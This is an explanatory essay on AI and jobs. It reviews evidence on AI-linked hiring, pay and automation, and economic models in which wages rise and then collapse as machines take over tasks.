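AI's net effect on employment could even be negative. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* estimates that AI reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year, or nearly 200,000 jobs, and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Goldman's economists found that job losses in occupations where AI is likely to replace people somewhat exceeded gains in occupations where it is more likely to assist them.

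Asking workers directly does not help much. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6 per cent said they had found one that did not exist before AI. The United States has about 160 million workers, so 6 per cent would be nearly ten million people, ten times The Economist's figure. Many respondents presumably defined AI jobs broadly.

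### Four sources of demand

The hiring linked to AI has at least four sources, and the argument about partial automation explains only one of them. The table gives the estimates The Economist reports for each.

| Source of demand | Estimates for the United States | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres and their power supply | 320,000 jobs above trend, or nearly 500,000 data-centre jobs | How much companies build each year |
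| Developing and installing AI | 640,000 to about one million AI-specific jobs | AI companies' budgets and adoption by other firms |
| Producing training data and checking AI's work | No separate estimate | Training budgets and how often AI makes mistakes |
| Higher demand for partly automated work | No estimate | Cheap AI, and buyers who respond to lower prices or better quality |

The building boom is the easiest to see. The Economist cites a Goldman Sachs calculation that annual spending on chips, data centres, cooling and power is about $500 billion above its 2022 level. LinkedIn counts nearly half a million data-centre jobs created between 2023 and 2025. *AI and the Labor Market*, an advocacy paper from the America First Policy Institute, cites a lower figure from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation of just over 110,000 construction jobs in 2024 alone. Average hourly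 earnings also rose in the year to June 2026, by more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that the job market for Americans without college degrees is "white-hot", despite a lull in office hiring.

AI has automated almost none of an electrician's work, so these gains don't come from partial automation. They are also the most likely to end when investment slows, because construction jobs depend on how much companies build each year, not on how many data centres exist. If construction stays at its present level, it stops adding jobs, and if it halves, about half of the jobs disappear, even though the number of data centres in the country is still growing. The technicians who run the finished buildings would stay, but running a data centre takes far fewer people than building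 one.

Developing and installing AI has created new office jobs. Advertisements for AI engineers, directors of AI and heads of AI have roughly doubled since 2023–24. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates from career histories that about 1 per cent of professional jobs, or around a million, would not exist without AI. LinkedIn counts roughly 640,000 new AI jobs between 2023 and 2025. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that LinkedIn's worldwide count is 1.3 million.

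New jobs building and installing AI are an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, also separates jobs customising and integrating AI from the productivity effect. Counts of such jobs probably overstate extra employment, because they include existing workers whose titles have changed, such as a data scientist who is now called an "AI engineer". How long the jobs last will vary. Investors fund much of the work on new models, and some installation work will end once the systems are running, though people will still have to maintain them.

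Data annotators produce training data for AI models by writing examples, labeling images and text, and judging the models' answers. LinkedIn includes them in its worldwide total, along with the engineers. Much of the work goes to contractors, and Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies it, doubts that it is a gain. In *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, he argues that executives eliminate positions, rehire the same people as insecure contractors through online platforms, and cite AI as the reason, though AI itself doesn't replace anyone. Where this happens, one person could be counted both as a job lost to AI and as a job created by it.

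Checking AI's output is harder still to count, because most of it takes place inside existing jobs. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57 per cent of managers had fixed or redone work that colleagues had done with AI. Trattner also discusses IKEA, whose customer-service bot now deals with nearly three quarters of the customers who use it. The company kept its 8,500 call-centre staff and retrained them to handle difficult cases and sell interior design by video. Trattner sees the staff who handle difficult cases as a check on the bot. The design sales are closer to Amodei's picture, in which people spend freed time on more valuable work. But IKEA is an example of keeping staff, and hiring more would depend on how many customers want to buy design advice.

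That leaves the extra demand for people whose own tasks AI has partly automated. The Economist describes this possibility but does not estimate its size. Its examples are paralegals and market-research analysts. Between 2023 and 2025, employment rose by about 11 per cent for paralegals and 6 per cent for analysts, compared with a national average of about 2.5 per cent.

The paralegal figure looks unreliable. *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined an earlier article in which the magazine reported that paralegal jobs grew by 21 per cent between 2022 and 2025. In the official series the post used, they fell by 2.6 per cent. The 11 per cent figure covers a different period, so it could be right, but estimates for a small occupation that disagree this much can't support an argument about how AI affected it.

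A crude calculation suggests that partial automation explains little of The Economist's million jobs. If most of LinkedIn's 640,000 AI-specific jobs are in technical professions, they account for nearly all of the 730,000 jobs above trend in those professions. That leaves about 90,000 for all other causes, including firms hiring more programmers because AI made software cheaper. Partial automation could account for more jobs than this, since changed job titles inflate the 640,000 and the 730,000 excludes any extra lawyers or accountants.

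But a fall in investment would affect this source of demand the least. A law firm that already uses AI to review documents would not stop just because companies were building fewer data centres. It might stop if AI developers had been selling their services below cost and had to raise prices.

### Radiology

Radiology is the most popular example of a profession that AI was supposed to eliminate but didn't. Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues that he was not wrong about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. They spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen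 blurred images and help draft reports.

But the United States is short of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Training programmes had a record 1,451 places in 2025, 5.2 per cent more than the year before, according to Makridis and Johnston, two economists writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket. Radiology is also one of the best-paid medical specialties. Makridis and Johnston regard radiology as a good example of AI assisting people, because the AI serves as a second reader while radiologists make the final diagnosis and talk to patients.

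The same facts fit an explanation in which AI did very little. Older people need more scans, and the population is ageing. Suppose the number of scans grows by 3 per cent a year and AI cuts the time per scan by 2 per cent a year (invented figures). Hospitals then need about 1 per cent more radiologists every year, even though AI alone would have reduced the number. Training adds to the shortage because it takes about five years after medical school and places are limited, so pay would be high with or without AI.

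Legal rules could also matter. Radiologists sign their reports and are responsible for them. Where the law or an insurer requires a doctor's signature, AI can't take over the last task, however well it reads scans. Such a requirement protects the radiologist's job, just as it protects a licensed surveyor whose software can diagnose damp, whether or not the remaining work has become more valuable.

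The backlog also makes radiology a weaker test of the argument. In the survey market, faster work led to job losses unless a lower price brought in enough new customers. A hospital with a month's backlog already has the extra customers, so any time AI saves goes into scans that doctors have ordered, and nobody loses a job, whatever the elasticity of demand. Radiology would be a better test once the backlog had gone, or if researchers compared radiologists' pay with that of other specialists who use AI less but have equally old patients and equally scarce training places.

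### How to tell the mechanism from a boom

The argument predicts more jobs and higher pay, but any boom produces them too. Prices can help to distinguish a boom from the effect of automation. If a housing boom brings surveyors more work, survey prices rise along with their pay. In the earlier example with elastic demand and a fixed number of surveyors, machines do half of each survey, and pay rises by 16 per cent while the price falls from $400 to about $283. Electrical contractors fit the first pattern, since builders are competing for people they can't find and AI hasn't made wiring cheaper.

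Evidence for the argument would therefore show that the product got cheaper or better, that people bought more of it, and that pay or employment rose in the partly automated job compared with similar jobs that AI has not changed. The comparison matters because a boom in law, for instance, would raise the pay of every kind of lawyer, including those whose work AI hardly affects. Better quality is the hardest part to measure. If clients pay the same for more careful legal advice, a researcher who looked only at prices would miss the gain.

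### Studies that come close

Makridis and Johnston compared the same industry across American states, where exposure to AI can differ because an industry may employ more programmers in one state than in another. By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10 per cent more output after inflation, 3.9 per cent more employment and a 4.8 per cent larger total wage bill. These averages combine two types of exposure with different results. Employment rose by about 4 per cent where AI needs a person to work with it, and pay rose too. Where AI can do tasks alone, employment did not clearly change and total pay fell slightly.

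The argument predicts roughly this pattern, but the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT and before GitHub sold Copilot to businesses. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early tools for programming and marketing, though that seems a large effect for the AI of 2021. The pandemic is another plausible explanation. Their method controls for anything that affected a whole industry or a whole state, but within an industry, the states with more programmers and office staff could also have adapted better to remote work.

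They calculate that workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, and conclude that firms kept the rest as profit. But some of that money must have paid for software and equipment, so profits probably rose by less. Their figures also imply that labour's share of output fell from 60 to about 57 per cent, which is three percentage points, not the five they report.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, try to measure the mechanism. Their model splits the effect of AI on hiring into a productivity effect, which raises a firm's demand for every type of worker, and the effect of changes in the tasks each type does. They use 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and look at the foreign affiliates of companies that have adopted AI. The decision to adopt often comes from elsewhere in the company,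 so it is less likely to reflect a boom in the affiliate's own market.

The affiliates' workforces became more senior, mainly because senior employment grew. Over five years, senior positions rose by 6.7 per cent and junior ones fell by 3 per cent, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). Senior employment also shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, as we would expect if AI makes experienced people in those jobs more valuable. But Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence for a productivity gain only suggestive, and the gain itself modest. They also identify adopters by their advertisements for jobs that involve generative AI, so some of the new senior staff may have been hired to install it, which is a different source of demand.

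Danish records suggest the opposite. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below trend than at other firms. Their employment was 25 per cent below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. The cause was slower hiring, and wages did not change.

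Like the drop in hiring at firms that adopted Copilot, this result is hard to reconcile with a strong productivity effect. But the whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Larger Danish adopters did not shrink in this way, so the findings don't necessarily conflict with growth at multinationals' affiliates. Flat wages are also weaker evidence in Denmark than elsewhere, because collective agreements cover about 82 per cent of Danish workers.

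American data don't show a general rise in pay for jobs exposed to AI. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* describes an analysis of 321 occupations by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, one of the two economists Amodei credited with the argument. They found that pay in highly exposed occupations has grown 6.7 per cent less than in others since 2023, with no clear effect on employment. The gap was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and there was none in the highest-paid quarter.

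AI may not have caused the gap. Emexmag reports that the Centre for British Progress found similarly slow pay growth in British occupations exposed to AI, but it began around 2019, years before ChatGPT. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that executives' talk of replacing people has made workers afraid to ask for higher pay. If so, AI could hold down pay even in jobs where it has not automated anything, just as the machine in the surveyor example weakened the surveyor's bargaining position without doing any work.

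The Dallas Fed found no relationship between exposure to AI and pay growth across 205 occupations. But it found that average weekly pay in computer systems design had risen by 16.7 per cent since autumn 2022, against 7.5 per cent nationally, while employment there lagged behind the rest of the economy. This could mean that the remaining work has become more valuable, or that firms employ fewer juniors. If half of a firm's staff earn $50 an hour and half earn $100, and a third of the juniors leave, average pay rises by almost 7 per cent without anyone getting a raise.

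Ahn and Carollo (2026) find that, relative to other workers, those highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find or switch jobs since language models arrived, but more likely to change what they do within their current job. Their earlier advantage in pay growth and hours has faded. So firms seem to be moving people to other tasks, as the argument requires, but without the stronger demand for workers that it predicts.

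Executives don't expect that demand either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three, the executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Output would have to grow as fast as productivity to keep employment steady, and they expect it to grow little more than half as fast. These forecasts can be wrong, and employees at these firms expect a small rise in jobs. But if nine firms in ten have seen no effect so far, extra demand for partly automated work can't yet explain much hiring.

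### Noah Smith's reading

The economist Noah Smith reads the evidence more hopefully. In a Labor Day 2026 post on Noahpinion, he points out that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job is close to a record, despite tariffs and a war with Iran. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, something would have to be offsetting the losses, and Smith thinks that could be AI itself.

Smith attributes most of the hiring to new tasks. Software engineers, for example, now decide what to ask AI for, check what it produces and fit the results into products. In a Census Bureau survey, 44 per cent of firms that use AI said it supplemented or improved work that an employee already did. Ten per cent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it introduced a task that nobody had been doing. Most firms reported no change in total employment, but more reported an increase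 than a decrease. Smith also cites Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies tend to hire, even at entry level, when they adopt more AI.

Smith acknowledges that the survey counts firms, not jobs. One large employer that cuts 5,000 jobs can outweigh a hundred small ones that each add ten. Companies that are already growing may also be quicker to buy AI, and a company that adopts AI can grow by taking customers from rivals. The high employment rate is reassuring about the whole economy, but it could be high because displaced office workers took jobs that AI has not affected, or because a building boom happened to create jobs at the same time.

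Smith's most striking example is translators, whose number has hardly changed since 2022 although AI translates well. A sceptic would ask what they now earn and do. If an agency pays a translator half as much per page to correct a machine's draft, and the translator completes twice as many pages, headcount and income stay the same and the agency's clients get the whole benefit. If the translator completes only 50% more pages, income falls by a quarter, but headcount would not fall until people began to leave.

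## What happens as machines take over nearly everything?

Even if AI is raising pay today, we can't infer much from that about pay once machines can do nearly all of the work. In the survey market, a free machine kept adding jobs until it took over the last human task, and then employment dropped to zero. Wages across a whole economy can rise and then fall in the same way.

The extreme case is the easiest to calculate. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks that are complements, so σ is below 1. Suppose machines are so plentiful that using them costs nothing. Relative to its level before any automation, the wage is then

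wage = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of all tasks that machines do.

| Share automated | Wage, σ = 0 | Wage, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the formula gives Amodei's tenfold gain at 90 per cent automation. People move into the remaining tenth of the tasks and do ten times as much of each. When σ is 0.5, the unlimited supply of automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, so output grows further. Workers receive all the output, because nothing else is scarce.

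When machines do 100 per cent of the tasks, the formula would mean dividing by zero. It no longer applies because production doesn't need people, so an extra worker adds only what an extra machine would. In Korinek and Suh's model, where one machine does as much as one person at any task it can do, the wage drops back to 1. The wage could have risen 10,000-fold by the time machines did 99 per cent of the tasks, and nobody could have predicted the drop from that trend.

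*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a LessWrong post, points out that automating 99 per cent of tasks need not eliminate 99 per cent of today's jobs, even if full automation would leave people with no work. The remaining tasks could in principle employ everyone.

Real machines are never free, so these wages are upper limits and not forecasts.

### What changes when the last human task goes

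Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, explains the reversal using a product that requires two sub-tasks. More of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. People and machines can replace each other within a sub-task that machines can do.

Suppose at first that machines have taken over the first sub-task and only people can do the second. People and machines are then complements. For example, suppose the two sub-tasks have equal weight and σ is 0.5. If the number of machines per worker rises from one to ten, output rises by 82 per cent and the wage more than triples. Labour's share of income rises from 50 to 91 per cent. But however many machines are added, output can't more than double and the wage can't more than quadruple from their starting levels, because people still have to do the second sub-task.

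Labour's share of income rises here because machines are becoming more plentiful in tasks they already do, rather than taking over new ones. Automation usually lowers that share.

Suppose machines can then do the second sub-task too. Output can now grow as fast as the supply of machines. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the wage eventually becomes constant while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If they are slightly imperfect substitutes, the wage keeps growing, but more slowly than output. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 4 and output grows by 8 per cent a year, the wage eventually grows by 2 per cent a year.

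Growiec's example of full automation, photography, is a poor one. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram. But Instagram never made cameras or film, and its users take and share the pictures for free. Kodak's workers lost their customers to a different product, much as bank tellers did.

Growiec also lets people in the model choose their hours. As machines improve, people work more under partial automation and less under full automation, and if machines are perfect substitutes for human work, people eventually stop working. Growiec calls this technological unemployment, but the typical household in the model owns machines and can live on the income from them. A person who owns no machines can't afford to stop working when wages are low.

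### When machines are scarce

Wages can also fall well before full automation. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the numbers of machines and workers are both fixed, so each newly automated task spreads the machines more thinly and crowds the workers into fewer tasks. The wage rises as long as the gain in output outweighs this crowding, then falls until an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

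Korinek and Suh plot the cases in the first and fourth rows of the table. The other rows and the exact peaks come from applying their formula.

| Machines per worker | σ | Share automated when the wage peaks | Peak wage | Share automated when the wage is back at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 38% | 1.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 70% | 4.7 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 6.8 | 91% |
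| 100 | 0.5 | 90% | 31 | 99% |

With more machines per worker, the wage peaks later and much higher. Stronger complementarity (a lower σ) also delays the peak. But the point at which the wage returns to its starting level depends only on the number of machines per worker, so stronger complementarity makes the fall steeper. With ten machines per worker and σ at 0.2, the wage loses 85 per cent of its value as the automated share rises from 82 to 91 per cent.

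This peak is the same kind of turning point as Autor and Kausik's wage-maximising labour share. In the table's examples with σ at 0.5, workers receive 85 per cent of income at the peak if there is one machine per worker, and 65 per cent if there are ten. Further automation can therefore start to lower wages while the economy is still far from fully automated and workers still receive most of its income.

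### The race to build machines

In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which pushes wages back up. Wages then depend on whether automation or the stock of machines grows faster.

Korinek and Suh model an economy where some tasks always remain for people, but fewer each year. With the numbers they use in their simulations, the stock of machines grows by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year. Wages grow fastest, at 18 per cent, when the human share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 15 per cent, wage growth drops to 6 per cent, and if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent, wages collapse.

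Eighteen per cent is far faster than any large economy has grown for long. If the stock of machines could grow by only 4 per cent a year, wages would collapse once the human share shrank by more than 4 per cent a year. How fast automation can proceed without wages collapsing therefore depends on how quickly the world can build chips, power plants and robots.

Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, a range they took from a 2023 estimate by Hinton. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of all work, such as most office jobs, while people still do a long tail of other tasks. Wages collapse here too. They start growing again after about nine years, once there are enough machines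 to make human labor relatively scarce, but this may come too late to help someone who was 55 at the start.

Chips could produce a similar dip in wages on a smaller scale, because existing equipment such as tractors can't be turned into data centres. When AI first becomes able to do a group of tasks, there aren't enough chips to do them all, so many people keep doing them. Wages fall as more chips take over that work. Once chips do all of it, additional chips complement the people who have moved to other tasks, and wages rise again.

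Limited raw materials make the outlook for wages worse. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, the stock of machines eventually stops growing while automation continues. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of slow, steady automation, wages then peak after about ten years, even though some tasks can always be done only by people.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists think human work will keep its value even if machines become better at everything. Their usual argument is comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should specialise in what they can produce while giving up the least of other things. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains it with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. A new technology then makes Adam ten times as productive at both, so he can grow 80 carrots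 or 20 bananas. He is now far better than Betty at growing either, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, while she gives up only two. Adam should therefore grow carrots and trade them for Betty's bananas. If he gives her up to four carrots for each banana, she can get as many as 20 carrots for her five bananas, twice what she could grow herself.

Hendrickson's rule for people and AI is that a person does a task if their wage per unit of work is lower than the cost of the computing power, or compute, that AI would need for it. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour and writes 20 survey reports an hour, while a person writes two. The person gets the work only at a wage below $1 an hour. If the machine becomes ten times as fast and still costs $10 an hour, that limit falls to 10 cents. Hendrickson expects the price of compute to rise as AI improves, because more people will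 want it. If the faster machine's price rose to $100 an hour, the person could again earn up to $1 an hour.

The argument depends on how scarce compute stays. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that it will stay scarce, partly because transistors are approaching the size of a single atom and chip makers can pack them only about 140 times more densely than now. But a limit on density doesn't limit how many chips people can make, and better software can do the same work with less computing.

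Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that support both sides. The first is that all the world's computers together matched only about 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Capacity has grown since then, but compute is probably still scarce enough to leave people plenty to do. The second is that capacity could grow by a factor of about 10³³ in the long run.

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage won't reserve essential work for people. If people alone did some essential task while machines did the rest, the machines' output would grow and the human output wouldn't. As the gap widened, it would eventually be worth using some compute on the human task too. In Hendrickson's example, Adam would start growing bananas himself once he had more carrots than he could use. People could still do the work, but they could earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to replace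 them.

The most serious objection is that a positive wage may be too low to live on. Hendrickson acknowledges this, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine what people will earn, how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains. In the banana example, Betty does well partly because she has her own land. If she had to rent it, Adam could outbid her, because the same field produces more for him. She would still have a comparative advantage in bananas, but no land to grow them on. Similarly, people need food, housing and energy, and the owners of machines may want the same land and power.

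People may be unable to find a job even at a wage they would accept. *Five misunderstandings* gives the example of chimpanzees, which could presumably do some useful work, but nobody hires them because training and communicating with them would cost more than the work is worth. People may one day be in the same position compared with much faster AI systems, if waiting for a person and checking the result costs more than using a machine.

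### Why people might not go the way of horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whom machines replaced completely. According to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026), the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Railways spread across the country in those decades and may even have increased demand for horses, which hauled freight to and from the stations. But by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over, farms had only about 3 million horses and mules, a decline that could not have been predicted from the eighty years of growing demand before 1920.

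Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people differ from horses. The first is that engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists. Because AI's advantage is uneven, more of it lets each person produce more by specialising. Tabarrok admits that this doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. This was part of what happened to horses when engines made food and transport cheap.

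Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. This ability has been the main source of rising wages for two centuries. But it supports wages only while a person using a tool is worth more than a machine using the same tool, and under full automation a tractor doesn't need a human driver.

The third difference between people and horses is that people own the machines and will spend the income on things that other people make, while horses owned and bought nothing. This is the most important difference, but it protects owners better than workers, because a person with no savings still depends on what owners choose to buy.

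Tabarrok's worst case is a fairly expensive robot with roughly human abilities. Like so-so automation, but on a much larger scale, it would take over many jobs without making the economy much richer.

### Will people pay for a human?

Albrecht thinks owners will keep buying human work. Machines would replace people as they replaced horses only if nobody bought anything that a person had helped to make, deliver or sell. As countries have grown richer, people have spent more of their income on services such as health care and restaurants, and Albrecht cites research in which higher incomes, rather than changing prices, explain over 75 per cent of that shift. He also cites experiments by Imas on how much people will pay for something that others can't have. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent, but raised the value of AI-made art by only 21 per cent.

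To show that labour's share of income needn't fall to zero, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy and that at least 30 per cent of spending on the rest goes to workers. Labour's share is then at least 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.30). He calls this the lowest possible figure, but it is only as reliable as the two assumed percentages. If the American labour share fell from its 2019 level to 4.5 per cent, output per hour would have to grow 13-fold just to keep the average wage unchanged.

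Albrecht also points out that the American industries that use software most pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 per cent in those that use it least. But software does only part of the work in these industries, so the comparison can't show what happens when software can do the rest.

Albrecht considers Philip Trammell's argument the best case against lasting demand for human services. Trammell argues that AI will keep inventing new products, and that each will compete with human services for people's money and time. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soft-drink market has fallen from half to below 20 per cent, mainly because there are now so many other drinks, not because people stopped liking it. Someone who spends an evening at a concert will also give up an evening of whatever entertainment AI can offer by then.

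Restrepo doubts that even a preference for human contact would last. An AI therapist might match the best in the world, know you perfectly, never get tired and always be available. Many people might still prefer a person, but probably fewer would if the AI were clearly better at helping them. Some human services seem safer than therapy. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still watch humans play because they want to see what a person can do, but very few people make a living from chess.

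Society could also reserve some work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If the law barred machines from these jobs, the cost of compute would no longer limit what they pay. In their simulations, slowing automation in this way keeps wages growing indefinitely, but the economy eventually forgoes nearly all the output it could otherwise have produced.

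Reserved jobs can support everyone's wages only if the economy also needs more of that work as it grows. Restrepo lists judicial work among the tasks that need not expand for the economy to grow. If he is right, a few judges might be well paid, but there would be far too few of these jobs for everyone. Reserving work for people would also become harder to defend as machines got better at it. For example, defendants might demand an AI judge if it were demonstrably fairer than a human one.

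### Could full automation raise wages?

Trammell argues that economic theory alone doesn't settle whether full automation raises or lowers wages. In almost any model, full automation would greatly increase output and greatly reduce labour's share of it, so the average wage could rise or fall.

Suppose machines can produce everything without people, but people and machines still complement each other slightly. Trammell's example is

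output = (√machines + √workers)²

leaving out his terms for technology. With one worker and one machine, output is 4 and the worker receives half of it, or 2. With one worker and 100 machines, output is 121. Labour's share has fallen to 9 per cent, but the wage has risen to 11.

If people and machines are perfect substitutes and nothing else is scarce, more machines leave the wage unchanged. Adding robots is then like adding people, and a country with twice as many people and twice as much equipment doesn't usually have lower wages. Korinek and Suh argue that wages would then settle at a low level. Trammell replies that this level is arbitrary, because other equally reasonable ways of extrapolating from today's economy to perfect substitution would give very different wages.

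Wages fall if people and machines are perfect substitutes and have to share something scarce, such as land. If a tenth of income goes to land, wages fall by 37 per cent when robots increase the effective workforce 100-fold, and by 75 per cent when they increase it a million-fold. Trammell considers this effect weak for now, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. That is reasonable for the first few doublings of the workforce, but much less so for a million-fold increase.

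Trammell thinks economists tend to overlook another way wages could fall. Much of what people earn today depends on equipment, such as a surgeon's operating theatre or a driver's lorry. If machines that work alone become far more productive, investors will put their money into those machines, and people will have less equipment to work with. Wages can then fall towards zero even without a shortage of land. Wages can still rise if the equipment people use improves as fast as the machines that work alone.

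Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, since wages can fall far below a peak and still end up higher than they started. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can grow again after a collapse if AI automates science and the discoveries make all work, including human work, more productive.

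Trammell expects that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages. Who owns the machines could then matter more to them than hourly pay.

### How long will people be needed?

Researchers disagree widely about how soon any of this will matter. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone AI companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, and he expects jobs to change radically. But he thinks putting a technology to use depends on much more than what it can do, as he and Kapoor argued about software engineers. He advises people to build skills that complement AI.

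Others expect AI to outperform people at almost every mental task fairly soon. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that this might be a few years away, or perhaps a decade. In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a few thousand days (three thousand is about eight years). Korinek and Suh used Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, for their simulations.

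Even if AI matches experts, a firm can't replace everyone without enough chips to run the AI, robots for physical work and, in some professions, permission to use them. If AI could do all office work by 2030 but robots took much longer, Korinek and Suh's closest simulation would be the one in which wages collapse and later recover.

If Narayanan is right, wages should keep growing for many years, especially for people whose work AI makes more productive but can't do alone. Under the shorter forecasts, wages could fall early if AI takes over tasks faster than companies can build chips and robots, or they could rise until almost everything is automated if machines are plentiful and the last few tasks prove hard to automate. A few more years of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the shorter forecasts. A fall in wages across the whole economy, without a recession to explain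 it, would be better evidence that automation had passed the point where wages peak, though people might still be needed for many tasks.

Average pay could also be misleading as an economy approaches full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that workers' total income can then shrink while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. In the paper's model, a job survives as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person, and AI can make that person more productive. If half of all jobs disappeared and pay in the rest rose by 20 per cent, the average wage would rise, but workers as a group would earn 40 per cent less.
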